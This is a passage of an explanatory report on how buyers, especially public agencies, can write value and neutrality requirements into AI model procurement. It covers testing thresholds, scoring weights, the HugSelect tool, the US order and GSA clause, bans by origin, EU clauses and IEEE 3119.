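### A duty that grows with stakes, means and information

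Under the OECD's voluntary guidance, the extent of a company's checks should be proportionate to its size, its involvement in a harm and the harm's severity, but even small companies are expected to check. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the guidance for missing many AI risks, so a builder needs a more specific rule for deciding when to test for a skew.

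One rule compares the cost of a test with the harm it could prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the base has a harmful skew, *q* the chance that the test would find it, and *L* the harm the builder could then prevent. Let *c* be the cost of the test, and *w* a weight that is higher for a builder who would find the cost harder to bear. The builder should run the test if

$$w\,c < p\,q\,L$$

Suppose the probability of a skew is 10%, and a thorough test costs $5,000 in staff time and would find an existing skew 80% of the time. A large company with a weight of 1 should run the test if the preventable harm is worse than a loss of $62,500. For a small company with a weight of 2, the threshold is $125,000. If a published study raises the probability of a skew to 50%, the thresholds fall to $12,500 and $25,000.

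Money is a crude measure of harm to a dying patient, but the health chatbot would pass either threshold on any reasonable valuation. A code formatter would fall below both, no matter how much money its maker has.

One objection is that this rule rewards companies for being small and ill-informed. A company could avoid reading studies that might raise *p*, and bad advice harms a patient just as much whether the company that gave it has eight employees or 8,000.

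The probability should reflect the evidence a builder could have found at reasonable cost, whether or not the builder looked for it. A small company that can't afford a test can still protect people by having its chatbot decline the riskiest questions. If the product exists to answer those questions, the company should not release it untested. Small companies can also share the cost of testing, as the OECD encourages them to do. For example, ten health companies could write one set of questions together, and each could run it on the models it is considering.

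The objection is still partly valid for products with moderate stakes, where small companies would run fewer tests and their users would encounter more undetected skews. Holding every company to a large company's standard would reduce that risk, but it would also force some small companies out of the market and leave fewer organisations choosing the bases everyone uses. A public buyer could reduce the difference in testing by paying for tests that all its suppliers can use.

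## Writing values into procurement criteria

Before paying for the chatbot in the last example, the health authority could have asked how it handles questions about stopping treatment. A buyer has to describe behaviour that someone can check, because any supplier can agree to provide a chatbot that "respects patients' values". For example, when a patient with advanced cancer asks about more chemotherapy, the chatbot should describe both further treatment and comfort care and leave the choice to the patient.

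A buyer can turn such a description into a requirement in several ways, or avoid the question by banning models from certain countries.

| Form | Example | What it achieves | How a supplier can comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | At least 90% of test answers describe both options | Excludes a poor product however cheap it is | Train the model on the test questions |
| Weighted score | Balance counts for 30% of the total | Rewards products that do better than the minimum | Submit a fine statement of principles, if the buyer scores statements instead of answers |
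| Document | A report of tests on treatment decisions | Gives the buyer something to check | Send a general model card that warns of possible bias |
| Contract term | The supplier must correct a reported skew within 30 days | Gives the buyer a remedy after signing | Promise "reasonable efforts" and keep records of meetings |
| Ban by origin | No models from a named country | Takes little effort to apply | Rename the base model and leave its origin out |

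Document requirements are the easiest for a provider to meet without changing its model, since few model cards report which values a model favors. A minimum standard is harder to get around if the buyer writes the test questions, keeps some of them private and runs them on the exact version it will receive. Contract terms matter most for hosted models, which a provider can update after the sale.

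### Scoring two models

Suppose a buyer scores two models from 0 to 1 on capability, cost and fit with its values. A higher cost score means a cheaper model, and fit is the share of test answers that match the buyer's description. Model A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and model B scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The buyer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

$$\text{total} = w_{\text{capability}}\,s_{\text{capability}} + w_{\text{cost}}\,s_{\text{cost}} + w_{\text{values}}\,s_{\text{values}}$$

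| Weights for capability, cost and values | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.80 | 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.74 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.70 | 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.76 |

The weights decide the winner, and a test can't determine them because they reflect how much capability and money the buyer would give up for a better fit. If capability and cost keep their original ratio of 5 to 3, B overtakes A once values count for more than about 30% of the total. The buyer should set the weights before it sees the bids, so that it can't pick a favourite first and then choose weights to match. Public buyers in the EU generally have to publish their weights in advance.

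A weighted score also lets a good price make up for any failing. With the first set of weights, a model with perfect scores for capability and cost and zero for values would total 0.80 and beat B. A minimum score for values prevents this. If the buyer requires at least 0.5, A is excluded under either set of weights.

With a floor, however, a measurement error can exclude a good model. If A's 0.4 came from 50 independent questions, a model with a true score of 0.5 would score 0.4 or lower about 10% of the time. With 200 questions, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

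### HugSelect

*HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, August 2026) presents a decision tool that applies the same kind of weighted sum to 71,274 models on Hugging Face. The paper argues that choosing a foundation model should be an explicit decision that others can audit. The user describes a project in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into weighted criteria. The tool excludes models that fail an essential requirement, ranks the rest, shows how much each criterion contributed, and varies the weights by 20% to see whether the ranking changes.

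HugSelect draws its criteria from three kinds of evidence: basic facts such as licence and size, capabilities described in model cards, and users' comments on Hugging Face, Reddit and Stack Overflow. It sorts the comments into categories from a software quality standard, such as reliability, security and efficiency. None of its criteria covers which views a model's answers favour on contested questions, or which of those questions it refuses to answer.

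The nearest category is safety, which in that standard means not endangering people, property or the environment. The tool put only 10 of the 30,214 comments it classified in this category. HugSelect needs at least three positive or negative comments to score a model on a quality, so at most three of the 71,274 models could have a safety score.

The paper's running example is an assistant that answers clinical questions and might advise patients. Its selection criteria are weighted 0.25 for generating text, 0.25 for a permissive licence, 0.20 for the file format, and 0.15 each for efficiency and reliability, which leaves no weight for values.

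The team tested the tool on 44 cases from published research, checking whether its top ten recommendations included the model the researchers had used. The tool's recommendations included that model in 61% of cases, compared with 64% for Claude and 52% for ChatGPT. This test measures agreement with past choices, so a tool could score well and still leave out considerations those researchers missed.

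A buyer could add a values criterion, because the design allows new ones, but would have to test the shortlisted models itself to get the scores. It should also treat a missing score as below the floor, because otherwise suppliers that publish nothing would have an advantage.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The US federal government began writing values into its AI purchases in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order. The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

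- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in their answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

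The word "intentionally" matters for inherited values. Llama's lean towards agency words was presumably an accident, so neither Meta nor a builder using Llama would have violated that part of the order. Chinese political censorship is a clearer violation because developers trained it in deliberately and it conflicts with historical accuracy. On those grounds, an agency could reject a product that repeats the Chinese government's account of Tiananmen without considering where the model came from.

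A supplier can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's ideological judgements, for instance by sharing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The rule is therefore partly a disclosure requirement, which is easier to meet than strict neutrality and probably more useful to a buyer.

### What suppliers must document

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires them to request at least four things from anyone selling a language model:

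- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- resources such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

A supplier could provide all four without having tested the model's political leanings. In an article for Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

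Agencies can request more from an optional list if the planned use calls for it, and that list is much closer to what a buyer concerned about values would want. It includes the methods and results of bias tests, system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, changes made to comply with another government's rules, and the country and type of any training done outside the United States. Agencies can also ask a supplier that did not develop the model to disclose its own fine-tuning, prompts and filters. The list has no separate item for the base model's name, although a full answer about foreign training would normally reveal a Chinese base model.

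Vought also adjusts the requirements to the product. Truth-seeking probably matters more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, while a chatbot for the public may need extra documentation. Resellers and companies that build on someone else's model may have less information to give, because they depend on the developer's cooperation. This is realistic, but it means an agency may learn least about products with the longest supply chains.

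Under the guidance, agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which helps them end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. A supplier that lied about meeting such a requirement could also face a claim for defrauding the government.

The guidance exempts national security systems and models acquired under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still check the open-source models before use. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

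### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into contract language. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March. It revised the draft in June and took comments until 3 August (Federal Register, 2026).

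Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the June draft still barred suppliers from embedding partisan judgements through training data, fine-tuning or prompts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that complained about the principles or the treatment of open-source AI. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that a company integrating someone else's model cannot guarantee the model's neutrality. The company can still test the model and report what it finds.

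The GSA issued the final wording at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the main changes. The table compares them with the March draft.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles, with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) named as a dogma | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity on factual questions |
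| Government tests | At any time, with benchmarks the government need not disclose | The government may test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | The supplier pays reasonable costs | The supplier pays up to 25% of the value of the affected order |

"Reasonable efforts" is a duty about process, so a supplier could meet it with a record of sensible training and testing even if the model still had a leaning. The government's own tests are much harder to satisfy with records alone, because a supplier cannot train a model on questions it has not seen.

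But keeping the standard secret as well as the test questions would leave suppliers guessing what counts as a failure. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that under the June draft, the government would have revealed its benchmarks only when it cited them as grounds for action against a supplier. The government could instead publish the standard with some sample questions and withhold the other questions to protect the test.

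Suppliers must also report within seven days any material change that substantially increases bias in a model's answers. This requirement addresses changes to hosted models after purchase, but not a leaning that a model had from the start.

The clause is already policy for new contracts, but it may still change. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a formal rulemaking must follow.

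### Should the government define neutrality?

The order's main argument is that the government, as a buyer, has a duty not to pay for models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. A public buyer also has a reason to be even-handed that most private buyers lack. People of every political party pay for its chatbots, and they may have no alternative when they need to ask about a benefit or a tax bill.

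In an interview for Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, accepted that the government should test for bias. But she objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what is ideological and an agency could use the label to turn away suppliers it dislikes. The law firm Baker Botts had made a similar point about the March draft. It warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require, as ideology.

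Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the requirement was unworkable "both technically and contractually". She greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". Her relief may be premature, since suppliers must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, although the final clause no longer lists them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the shorter version was less open to political abuse, but that an official could still use it to pressure a supplier.

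The critics are right that the definition is poor. The order names DEI as its only example of a dogma, so an agency could apply it strictly to one side of politics and hardly at all to the other. The budget office's guidance briefly suggests a better idea, which is to test models with pairs of prompts on political topics. A model that will write a persuasive essay for stricter immigration rules would then have to write one for looser rules too. Someone still has to decide which requests are equivalent, but the standard applies to both sides and a supplier can check its own compliance.

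The order covers only what the federal government buys, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. China's rules apply to services offered to the public. This difference would matter less in practice if developers trained one model to meet the order's requirements and sold it to everyone.

### Bans by origin

In early 2025, Taiwan, Australia and several US states, including Texas and New York, barred DeepSeek from government devices, mainly over security concerns. Such a ban stops an official from opening the DeepSeek app, but it may not cover an American product that contains DeepSeek's weights.

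The GSA's March draft would have gone much further by limiting contractors to AI systems developed and produced in the United States, with no components developed or controlled by foreign entities. It would have ruled out Harvey's Tenet and Cursor's Composer 2, because their base models come from Moonshot, and any product built on France's Mistral models or Switzerland's Apertus.

The June draft apparently dropped the American-only rule, according to Venable. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed a move towards risk-based screening of foreign ownership, but warned that some obligations were still unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Prime contractors have to pass certain terms down to their suppliers, but a developer that only posts its weights online has no contract with the companies that download them.

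The final clause solves this problem for only some models. Contractors need not pass down its requirements on origin and foreign control for a "fully open model", whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. A model with only public weights, such as Kimi K3, is not exempt. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can check a fully open model's training data for signs of deliberate censorship.

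A ban by origin may be a reasonable response to security risks or a fear of losing access, because these depend more directly on who controls the supplier than a model's values do. Such a ban does not replace testing the model's values.

A buyer that wants such a ban has to decide how far up the supply chain it applies. A model can be built on a banned model, trained on a banned model's answers, or graded by a banned model during training, and the contract should specify which of these count. The buyer also needs to know the base model's name. The March draft would have given contractors 30 days after winning a contract to disclose every AI system they used, which is too late to help an agency choose between bids.

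### Anthropic and "any lawful purpose"

A buyer can also reject a supplier because it does not want the supplier's limits on use. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) recounts.

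The GSA's March draft, released soon afterwards, would have applied a similar demand to every supplier. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred AI systems from refusing work because of their suppliers' discretionary policies. But it stated that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. Developers train many refusals into the weights, so a supplier could have removed the restrictions from its contract and delivered a model that still refused some requests. The June draft pulled back the licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

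Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that by October the GSA was expanding an agreement that gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage. Agencies could evidently buy from Anthropic again.

The dispute was more about what customers may do with a model than about how the model answers contested questions, but it still matters when choosing a base model. A builder with federal customers could have lost them because its product ran on Claude, even if the builder had no dispute with the government. Such a builder should read the upstream developer's usage policy before choosing a model, and keep its prompts, tests and training data in a form that works with other models.

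### The EU's model clauses and IEEE 3119

European public buyers can use model contractual clauses for AI, which procurement specialists wrote with the European Commission's support. The March 2025 version has a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The clauses are voluntary, and a buyer attaches them to its ordinary contract. They oblige the supplier to manage risks, control data quality, document the system and allow human oversight, much as the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

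The clauses leave many details, such as the system's intended purpose and required accuracy, to annexes that the buyer and supplier fill in. The standard wording doesn't specifically address political or moral leanings. A health authority could use the annexes to require balanced answers about stopping treatment and to set out how it will test for them. If it leaves the annexes vague, the supplier can comply by producing the usual documents.

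IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes how a public body should run the purchase. It covers five tasks: defining the problem, evaluating the supplier, evaluating the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. The standard is voluntary and doesn't set a pass mark for values.

The EU clauses provide wording for the contract, while IEEE 3119 helps a buyer work out what the contract should require. Defining the problem is probably the most important of the five tasks for addressing values, because that is when a buyer can consult the people the product will affect. A buyer could follow the IEEE process and write the results into the EU annexes.

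Unlike the other two, the American clause explicitly gives the government the right to run its own automated tests on the product. European buyers would do well to copy that right, but with a published standard.

### Criteria for a private buyer

A private company can ask for much the same evidence without writing a long contract. The criteria below are for a company that has already listed the contested questions that will come up in its product.

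| Criterion | Evidence the supplier can produce |
|---|---|
| The buyer knows what the model derives from | A signed statement naming the base model, its version, and any models used to generate or grade training data |
| Answers meet a minimum standard on the buyer's questions | Access to the exact version on offer, so that the buyer can run private questions in every language it needs |
| The supplier has looked for leanings | Its test questions, methods, results and a sample of full answers, or a plain statement that it ran no tests |
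| The supplier knows what its own training changed | Results for the same questions before and after fine-tuning |
| Updates do not bring in a new skew unnoticed | A commitment to 30 days' notice, with access to the new version for testing |
| The buyer can act on a serious skew | A contract term with a deadline for correction and a right to leave without penalty |

The buyer should reject candidates that fall below the minimum standard and use scores to compare the rest. It should not disqualify a supplier for honestly saying it ran no tests if the buyer can run its own. It should disqualify a supplier that makes a false statement about the base model, because the buyer relies on that information to look up published tests.

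A small company may not be able to negotiate any of this with a large model developer. It can still test the model with its own questions through the API before signing up, and repeat the test after each update. A company buying a code formatter probably needs to know only the name of the base model.
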